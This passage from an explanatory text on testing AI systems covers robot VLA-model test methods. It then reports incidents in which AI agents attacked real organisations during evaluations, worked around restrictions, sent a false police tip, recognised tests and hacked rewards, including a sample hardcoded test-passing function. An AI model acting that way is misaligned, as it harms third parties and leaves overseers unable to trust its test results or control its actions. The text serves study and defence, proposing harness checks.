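Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *VLATest*, were among the first to apply fuzzing to VLA models. Their program can vary ten properties of a scene: the type, position and orientation of the target object, the same three properties of the other objects, the number of other objects, the brightness of the light, and the camera's position and angle. They generated 18,604 scenes for four tasks and tested seven models released between 2022 and 2024.

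The basic test used 1,000 scenes per task, with up to three other objects on the table:

| Task | Condition for success | Average of seven models | Best model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up an object | Lifted 2 cm for five frames | 12.8% | 34.4% |
| Move A near B | A is within 5 cm of B | 6.0% | 12.7% |
| Put A on B | A rests stably on B | 1.2% | 2.3% |
| Put A into B | A is completely inside B | 0.5% | 1.1% |

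Developers had reported success rates of 30% to 92% for five of these models, on their own choice of tasks.

Wang and colleagues then repeated the 1,434 successful runs, changing only the lighting, which they made up to 20 times brighter or dimmer. About 61% still succeeded. Only 34% succeeded after small changes to the camera's position and angle, which could happen in a workshop if someone bumped the camera.

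When the lighting changed, OpenVLA, the largest model, lost almost two thirds of its successes at picking up objects. Yet under every lighting change it repeated all 127 of its successes at moving one object near another. This difference looks odd, so it would be worth checking that the simulator applied the changes in both tasks.

The researchers also measured coverage, the share of table positions where the target object had appeared. A hundred scenes covered about 64% of the positions, and a thousand covered all of them. As with neuron coverage, a full score is easy to reach and leaves a lot out, in this case the light, the camera and the other objects.

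### Five relations for a moving arm

Each new task needs its own goal check, and somebody has to write it. Valle, Segura and colleagues (2026), in *Metamorphic Testing of Vision–Language Action–Enabled Robots*, used metamorphic relations instead, comparing the path of the robot's hand before and after a change:

| Change | Example | Expected path |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Synonym | "Grab the apple" | Nearly the same |
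| Extra object | A cup 10 cm from the apple | Nearly the same |
| Brightness | A slightly darker room | Nearly the same |
| Negation | "Don't pick the apple" | Clearly different |
| Target moved | The apple is 15 cm further left | Different by a similar amount |

The study compared paths using the Fréchet distance. If a person walks one path and a dog on a lead walks the other, each at any speed but without turning back, this distance is the length of the shortest lead that lets both get from start to finish. If the arm moves straight to the apple in one run, but swings 15 cm to one side in a second run with a cup on the table, the distance between the two paths is 15 cm. That breaks the relation at a tolerance of 10 cm but satisfies it at 20 or 30 cm, the other two tolerances tested.

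The measure does not account for speed, so an arm that follows the same path three times as fast scores a distance of zero. The recorded path also leaves out the gripper, so an arm can follow it perfectly and still fail to pick up the apple. This is one reason to keep the goal check.

Valle and colleagues tested five VLA models in simulation on the same four tasks. They started from 1,864 runs that had passed the goal check and applied all five changes to each, which gave 9,320 follow-up runs. These are the numbers of follow-ups that each method flagged:

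| Tolerance | Goal check only | Relation only | Both | Total flagged |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Strict (10 cm) | 640 | 3,527 | 3,655 | 7,822 |
| Medium (20 cm) | 1,776 | 1,991 | 2,519 | 6,286 |
| Loose (30 cm) | 2,877 | 882 | 1,418 | 5,177 |

(The paper prints 8882 for the relations at the loose setting, but its total requires 882.)

The goal check flagged 4,295 follow-ups, or 46%, at every setting, because the tolerance affects only the relations. The relations flagged 77%, 48% and 25%, from the strictest tolerance to the loosest. The relations' percentages are a poor measure of the robots, because Valle and colleagues had set the tolerances at about the 20th, 50th and 80th percentiles of the distances in a preliminary analysis. Roughly 80%, 50% and 20% of the runs should therefore break a relation that requires an unchanged path, however well the robots perform.

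At the medium tolerance, 56% of the follow-ups that broke a relation also failed the goal check, compared with 37% of those that satisfied the relation. A changed path is therefore a sign that the robot failed its task, but not a strong one.

### When a changed path is a fault

If an instruction uses "grab" instead of "pick" and the arm approaches the apple from the other side, the change is harmless. The same change could matter a great deal next to a worker who expects the usual movement. Valle and colleagues describe violations only as potential faults. Two experts watched videos of 192 failures. Those found by the relations included collisions, shaky movements and needless detours that the goal check had passed. The study gives no false-alarm rate, so the 1,991 extra cases at medium tolerance can't all be assumed to be faults.

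The extra object is the most doubtful of the five changes. It caused the most violations in 14 of the 20 model-task combinations at the loose tolerance, but an object 10 cm from the apple may well be in the gripper's way, in which case a detour is the right response.

Ordinary variation between runs may explain other violations, but Valle and colleagues don't report how far two paths differ when nothing has changed.

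The goal check may misjudge negated instructions. The researchers ran it on every follow-up but did not state whether they reversed it for instructions such as "Don't pick the apple". If they did not, an arm that correctly stayed still would have failed the check while satisfying the relation, and would appear in the table under "goal check only". An arm that lifted the apple as before would appear under "relation only". Negated instructions make up a fifth of the follow-ups, so as many as 1,864 of the 4,295 goal-check failures could be correct behaviour.

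A larger tolerance also makes the negation test stricter, because the formula requires the two paths to differ by at least the tolerance. The otherwise loose 30 cm setting is therefore the hardest to satisfy, which may be why negation caused the most violations in four of the remaining combinations at that setting.

Relations based on logic do not require choosing a tolerance. In *MetaSpace*, Xu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) asked robots and other agents driven by multimodal models about what they saw while carrying out tasks. If an agent reports that the sofa is east of the table and the table is east of the door, it must also report that the sofa is east of the door. Other relations come from geometry. For example, the direct distance between two objects cannot exceed the distance by way of a third.

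Xu and colleagues ran 30,300 tests on six agents and found 90,422 errors, or about half of all answers if every agent took every test. The agents' average scores were between 0.44 and 0.52, compared with 0.96 for people, and they had more difficulty with directions than with sizes and distances. An agent can make such errors and still complete its task. In one example, an agent 1.7 metres tall judges a 2-metre door to be 1.8 metres high and still gets through.

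These tests check answers to questions, not movements, so a low score doesn't show how often an arm would miss an apple. Like metamorphic tests of chatbots, they also don't detect consistent errors, such as always confusing east with west.

### A check for every step

A goal check can also pass a run for the wrong reason. In one simulated run, a robot had to store a bottle in a cabinet but left it outside, in front of the open door. Closing the door pushed the bottle in, and the goal check recorded a success.

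This example comes from Valle, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *MANGO*, who used several language models to write more detailed checks. For "store the bottle of water in the fridge", the models produce four steps, each with its own check:

1. Open the fridge: the door is open.
2. Pick up the bottle: the robot is holding it.
3. Place the bottle in the fridge: it is inside.
4. Close the fridge: the door is closed.

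If the robot never opens the door, the first check fails and the developer knows where to look, whereas the goal check would show only that the task had failed.

The generated checks agreed with the benchmarks' own goal checks in 91% of 2,814 runs. That figure excludes checks that the simulator could not execute, which made up 21% of the generated checks for one benchmark and about 7% for the other. Valle and colleagues inspected all 263 disagreements. In 85 of them, the language models had filled in a simulator function wrongly. In about 25, including runs like the one with the bottle, the generated check was right and the goal check was wrong.

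Another 48 came from a task in which the object sometimes bounced out of its container. The generated check passed these runs because the robot had put the object in. Valle and colleagues agree with that result and attribute the bouncing to unrealistic physics in the simulator. But the object did end up outside the container, and a check that ends once a step is complete would also miss a real bottle falling out of a fridge.

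At first, the generated checks correctly identified the failed step in only half of the cases. Two faulty simulator functions caused some of the errors. One measured an object's height from the ground instead of the table, so an object resting on the table could count as lifted. After the researchers corrected both functions, accuracy rose to 78%, with 100% on the first benchmark and 70% on the second. Both goal checks and step checks depend on such functions, so a team should test the functions before testing the robot.

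### Searching for failures and training on them

VLATest's scenes are random. Kanwal, Valle and colleagues (2026), in *FATE-VLA*, learn from each run where the next failure is likely to be, much as some falsification tools do for cruise controllers. After the first successes and failures, their program trains a simple model to predict failure from the object's type, position and orientation. In one version, it then generates a set of candidate scenes and runs the one with the highest score:

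score = α × predicted chance of failure + (1 − α) × distance from earlier scenes.

The weight α rises from near 0 to 0.85 as testing proceeds. For example, one candidate might have a 90% predicted chance of failure and a distance of 0.2, and another 40% and 0.8. Halfway through, when α is 0.5, they score 0.55 and 0.60, so the program tries the second, less familiar scene. Near the end, when α is 0.85, they score about 0.80 and 0.46, so it picks the first, where failure is more likely.

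These are the shares of 200 simulated picking scenes that ended in failure, averaged over ten repetitions:

| VLA model | Random scenes | Scenes chosen for variety alone | Best guided version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EO-1 | 36.7% | 38.0% | 60.0% |
| GR00T-N1.6 | 35.6% | 36.5% | 65.3% |
| π0 | 54.0% | 55.5% | 73.7% |
| OpenVLA | 95.3% | 95.7% | 97.5% |

Variety alone added almost nothing, so nearly all of the improvement came from the prediction. The program found harder scenes for GR00T-N1.6, and its success rate was 34.7% rather than 64.4%. Kanwal and colleagues describe this as a fall in the success rate, though the model itself had not changed. The 65.3% failure rate is therefore not an estimate of how often the arm would fail in use. The experiment also covered only one task and seven objects.

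*VLAMotor* (Liao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses the failures to improve the model. It first searches for scenes that produce internal states far from those of the training examples, on the theory that training covered such scenes poorly, and discards scenes that resemble each other. In a comparison on two models, 90% of its scenes caused a failure, compared with 84% of VLATest's.

A language model that can view images diagnoses each failure and chooses from 16 repair skills, such as locating the object again or changing the gripper's width. Conventional motion-planning software then carries out the repair in the simulator. If the repaired run passes the goal check, it is added to the training data. The model trained on this data can therefore learn to imitate a run that passed for the wrong reason.

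Three models together passed 92 of 1,200 simulated tests before this training and 683 of 1,200 afterwards. Liao and colleagues used different tests each time and chose the first set to provoke failures, so the real improvement may be smaller. When a retrained model failed a test, they also ran that test five more times. If one success in those reruns counted as a pass, the second score is closer to a pass@6 than to an ordinary success rate.

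### From the simulator to a real arm

Liao and colleagues then tested one of the models, π0.5, on a real arm in 80 new scenes whose objects and layout matched a simulated version. The original model failed in all 80, and the retrained one succeeded in 46. This comparison is fairer than the simulated one because both models faced the same scenes. It is good evidence that training on simulated failures can help a physical robot.

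It also gives a rough idea of how well simulated scores predict real ones. These are the success rates of the retrained model:

| Task | Simulation, 100 runs per task | Real arm, 20 runs per task |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pick up | 79% | 75% |
| Move near | 65% | 65% |
| Put on | 49% | 50% |
| Put in | 43% | 40% |

Some of this close agreement must be luck, because even if the true rates were identical, results from 20 runs per task would rarely match this closely on all four tasks. The 95% interval for the overall real success rate runs from about 47% to 68%. The comparison also covers only one model and one arm, in scenes that the researchers had matched to the simulator, so it can't show what happens with a worn gripper or an object missing from the simulator. Matching averages also don't show that the simulator predicts which individual scenes will fail, which a developer would need to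 know to choose real tests.

Real tests are also harder to score, because software has no exact record of where the apple is, so people usually have to watch and decide whether the arm succeeded. A model that judges video could do some of this work. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes one that now looks for failures in raw video instead of still images, so it can catch problems mid-task. Testers would have to compare its judgments with people's, as they do for models that judge text.

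### A success rate of 96% in a factory

*Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) introduced Google DeepMind's newest VLA model in November 2026. The announcement described a trial on working production lines at two Mercedes-Benz plants, in Hungary and Germany. Apptronik's humanoid robot Apollo 2 took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and placed them in trays in the order each car needed. *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz* (Infobae, 2026) reports that the robot succeeded 96% of the time and that DeepMind calls the trial a pilot.

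This is far better than the simulated results above, but the models in those studies were mostly older, and the testers deliberately varied the scenes. Apptronik's chief executive said the models had improved greatly in a few weeks of more training and had lost very little performance in the move to the factory.

A 96% success rate is hard to interpret without the number of attempts. If the robot succeeded in 48 of 50 attempts, the true rate could be anywhere from about 86% to over 99%, while 960 successes in 1,000 would narrow that range to about 95% to 97%. The definition of an attempt also matters. If 96% is the rate for single brackets and a tray holds ten, only about 66% of trays would be right without a correction, assuming the errors are independent. The percentage also doesn't show how fast the robot worked, how often a person had to help, or whether the robot bumped into anything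 during successful attempts.

UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Kanishka Rao, a director at DeepMind, expects the remaining failures, the last 4%, to be difficult to remove. The model also runs on cloud servers, which delays the robot's responses, so a factory would want to test what the arm does when the connection is slow.

DeepMind tested safety separately. Safe completion of tasks rose by 33% with obstacles nearby and by 43% with people nearby, although these increases don't show how often the robot was still unsafe. DeepMind also released a set of disguised requests for dangerous actions, which a robot should refuse. Infobae reports a resistance of 99.5% for the language model that supervises the robot, while UA.News reports a safety rate of 98.8%. Both figures concern the decision to refuse, not whether an arm carries out a harmless instruction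 safely.

A high score on brackets is also weak evidence of how well a robot will do other work. The previous model, Gemini Robotics 2, succeeded in 92% of attempts to unscrew a light bulb, but only 36% of attempts to screw one in and 32% of attempts at a dustpan task, according to the company's results in Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control*. Parada said that developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular situations and the ability to do many kinds of task. A factory that retrains its robot for a new part should therefore repeat the tests on the old parts.

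## Tests that reached real systems and models that recognise a test

A robot arm can break things during a test, so developers try it in a simulator first or keep people away from it. In 2026, several AI companies found that their models had acted on real systems during tests, although tests of software agents had seemed safer because they used made-up customers and databases. A language model may also recognise a test and behave differently in it. Conventional programs rarely cause either problem. For example, a test can call `parking_fee(90)` without charging anyone, and the function returns 4 for both testers and drivers.

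### Exercises with an open internet connection

Anthropic measures its models' hacking ability with capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to find a hidden piece of information on another machine in a fictional network. An outside company, Irregular, built some of these exercises. The prompts told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access. But the two companies had misunderstood each other about the set-up, and the machines were online. In seven runs, the models attacked real organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three incidents in July, and Anthropic added a fourth in September:

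| Model | What it did | Response to signs that the target was real |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.6, early version | Broke into outside systems after failing to abort its task | Not yet studied in depth |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | In four runs, attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target | Recognised that the company was real and continued |
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a harmful software package that 15 real systems installed | Reasoned that the internet was simulated and continued |
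| Internal research model | Broke into an unrelated company's application | Concluded that the target was real and stopped |

Anthropic began searching its test runs for incidents on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its own models had escaped from a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Within a day, Anthropic found three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. The two affected organisations it could reach had not detected anything. Anthropic found a fourth incident, from January, only in August because its first search had missed some of the runs with internet access.

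Before July, Anthropic usually reviewed only a sample of its test records. The first three incidents occurred in six of the 141,006 runs it searched, so a random sample of 1,000 runs would have had about a 4% chance of including any of those six. A later search of 481 million records found no other case as severe.

Meta and Google have also confirmed that their models entered real companies' systems during tests, as CNN reported in August and The Indian Express in September.

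### Whether to blame the set-up or the model

In July, Anthropic judged the incidents to be closer to a failure of the test set-up than of the models' alignment, since the prompts had given the models false information. It changed its mind in September, after its researchers had restarted the models from points within the original runs and edited the evidence they saw. When the researchers made it clearer that Mythos 5 was on the real internet, the model wrote more about possible harm but acted much as before. It stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 shown the same evidence without the preceding run were much more likely to conclude it came from a real system.

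The research model may have stopped by luck, since it continued the attack in most reruns. Opus 4.7 attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack.

Anthropic concluded that the models had reasoned in a biased way about whether the internet was real and had recklessly pursued a narrow task. It found no attempt to hide evidence and no goal beyond the exercise. It also said its July claims about what the models believed were too strong, given that they were based only on what the models had written.

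Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October, covers milder cases. Models submitted forms on real websites, got around limits on data access and, in one case, exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia crime website* (2026), Anthropic described most of the behaviour as persistence, meaning that Claude works around a restriction when it can't finish a task.

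The false tip came from Claude Haiku 4.5, which was inventing example tasks on random web pages and carrying them out. One page was about an unsolved homicide, and the model sent the police an invented sighting. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* explains that the model's instructions forbade logging in and sharing personal information, but not submitting forms. The model sent the tip on 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. The website had marked the tip as spam, but the police called the delay unacceptable.

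Anthropic then cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can establish that its safeguards are reliable. The company's new blocking tools stopped every reported case in its own tests, according to The Tribune's *Anthropic restricts internet access in internal AI evaluations after Claude bypasses safeguards*. This is a useful regression test, but it covers only known cases.

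### Checks for the harness

A harness that runs capable agents needs some of the protection that a live system has. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out practices for its outside testers. Together with the incidents, they suggest these checks:

1. Verify isolation before every run. For example, a script inside the test environment could try to reach several outside addresses, and the harness would start the run only if every attempt failed.
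2. Confirm that the task has a solution within its limits. When the intended target is offline, agents tend to look for another way to finish.
3. State the limits as instructions. "You should not access the internet" still applies if someone has left a connection open, whereas "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
4. Record the agent's actions and network traffic, and have a monitor check them during the run. If the agent goes outside its limits, the monitor blocks the action, ends the run and alerts a person. The agent also needs a working way to stop, which the early version of Opus 4.6 apparently lacked.
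5. Make one named person responsible for effects outside the test, including telling anyone affected.

The monitor shouldn't depend on the agent's account of what it is doing. Anthropic tried its newer monitors on records of the incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning after a run, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it wrongly concluded from the reasoning that the internet was simulated. A rule that stops the run at the first connection to an outside address avoids this error because it doesn't use the model's reasoning.

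Such a rule doesn't work for tests that need the internet. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too. The limits, the monitor and the responsible person matter more in such tests. Ghaffary reports in *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites* that US officials now require AI companies to notify affected parties and deal with such incidents.

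### When a model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Volkswagen's emissions software is a well-known example of a product that recognised its test. In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency found that some of the company's diesel cars detected an official test from signs such as steering wheel position. The cars ran their full emission controls during the test but emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides on the road.

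Volkswagen's engineers wrote the rule for detecting tests, so an investigator could in principle find it in the code. A language model learns what tests look like from its training, without anyone writing such a rule and usually against its developers' wishes. Developers can still use the method that exposed Volkswagen and compare behaviour in tests with behaviour in normal use.

Models sometimes write that they suspect a test. Claude Opus 4.6 reasoned explicitly about whether it was in training or a test. According to Upstox, Anthropic reported that this had a "moderate effect" on the model's behaviour, generally making it comply more with safety expectations. According to TechRadar, Anthropic's researchers also examined the internal states of Claude Mythos Preview and found awareness of its situation that it often did not express in its answers.

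Unspoken recognition makes a test result hard to correct. Suppose a model takes a forbidden action in 5% of runs when it suspects nothing and in 1% when it recognises a test, and that it recognises 80% of tests. (These numbers are invented.) The test will then show a rate of

0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 5% = 1.8%,

although the rate in real use is 5%. A tester might try to correct this by discarding every run in which the model mentions a test. If the model mentions only half of its suspicions, the remaining runs still include twice as many with silent recognition as without any, and their average is

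(0.4 × 1% + 0.2 × 5%) / 0.6 = 2.3%.

Recognising a test can also make a model behave worse. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reason about what a test is meant to check obeyed warnings less often in comparable tests than in real use. OpenAI's experiments suggest that the effect depends partly on what the model thinks the test is about. For example, a model might treat a warning in a test as an obstacle in a puzzle, but take the same warning seriously in real use.

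The results of Anthropic's simulation of the Mythos 5 incident are similarly ambiguous. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. But the two newer models did so only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated. The 30% figure could therefore overstate the danger, or it could be about right, since Mythos 5 made the same statement while attacking real systems.

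Developers try to make tests harder to recognise by building them from real use. OpenAI takes past conversations, removes identifying details and has a new model continue them. For agents, a second language model imitates the tools, using a saved copy of the files and the recorded tool responses. The agent can then take actions that were not in the original session, which a plain recording would not allow. However, an invented tool response may contradict an earlier one, and better models notice more of these contradictions.

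One can reasonably argue that evaluation awareness does little harm. Anthropic did not think evaluation awareness was hiding important problems in Opus 4.6, because the company also examined the model's internal states and its behaviour in pilot use. OpenAI found that models with better test scores still tended to behave better in real use, so the scores could help rank models even if the rates measured in tests were wrong. Recognising a test also doesn't give a model an ability it lacks, so a refund agent that recognises one still has to find the right order.

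This argument works better for tests of ability than for tests of rare misconduct, where a safety decision may depend on the exact rate. But a model could deliberately underperform on an ability test, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic treats this as a possibility in its 2026 risk report, according to Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*. The company also concedes that its models may recognise tests more often than its methods can detect.

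### Passing the test without doing the task

A model that recognises a test may also look for its answers. Hugging Face, the company that OpenAI's models broke into, hosted the answers to the test they were taking, according to Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*. Reward hacking, which means earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading, usually takes a more modest form. Suppose one test of the parking function wrongly expects a 90-minute stay to cost 5 euros instead of 4. An agent can pass by adding two lines:

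```python
def parking_fee(minutes):
    if minutes == 90:
        return 5
    if minutes <= 30:
        return 0
    hours = math.ceil(minutes / 60)
    return min(2 * hours, 20)
```

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, gave agents programming problems with exactly this kind of fault. One visible test contained a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade writing code for particular test inputs and told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Vaid ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents and recorded the design and main comparisons before each one. These are some of the results for gpt-5.6-luna, the model in most of the experiments:

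| Situation | Agents that cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Working alone | 7% |
| In a team, before anyone had submitted work | 33% |
| After seeing only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| After seeing a teammate's cheat marked "accepted" | 94% |
| After an AI reviewer had judged a teammate's cheat, almost always rejecting it | 34% |

Much of the early cheating came from one sentence in the team instructions, which told agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. When Vaid gave that sentence to agents working alone, 30 of 68 cheated. Among team agents with an empty record who did not get the sentence, 4 of 68 cheated.

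Once agents had seen a cheat, it was hard to stop them from copying it. Adding a note that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance reduced copying only from 96% to 68%. A teammate's warning in the team chat worked much better before the cheat was accepted. With the warning, 20% of agents cheated when the cheat had no label, compared with 82% when the record marked it as accepted. Agents who had seen an accepted cheat also cheated more on their next problem (70% compared with 32%). This difference nearly disappeared when a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes.

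Other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 runs where it could see an accepted cheat. That result may not hold in other settings, and Vaid cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid's experiments used only programming problems with one faulty test, and in most experiments Vaid planted the first cheat. They show how easily cheating can spread, but don't measure how often it starts in ordinary work.

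The audits of agent benchmarks found that faulty tests occur in ordinary work, and such tests can do more damage in training. In spring 2026 Anthropic flagged over 10% of its training environments for problems that included broken tasks and exploitable grading. It later trained a model on 80 environments that earlier models had exploited or reviewers had found exploitable. In simulations, the resulting model tried to break out of its test environment and tampered with its own reward. The model had misbehaved less before this training.

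A set of tests is therefore a poor specification for an agent that can read it, because the agent can pass the tests while ignoring the rule they are meant to check. A benchmark can encourage this by counting only passed tests. Opus 5.5's 84 honest reports would all score zero on such a benchmark, so testers should count a correct report of a faulty test as a success.

Vaid recommends marking work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests. These would catch a program that only stores the visible answers, but they could miss the altered parking function, which is right for every stay except 90 minutes. A metamorphic relation that a longer stay should never cost less would catch it, because the function charges 5 euros for 90 minutes and 4 for 91. A program that calculates every fee correctly satisfies the relation but fails the visible test, and anyone who investigates that conflict will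 find that the test's expected answer is wrong.
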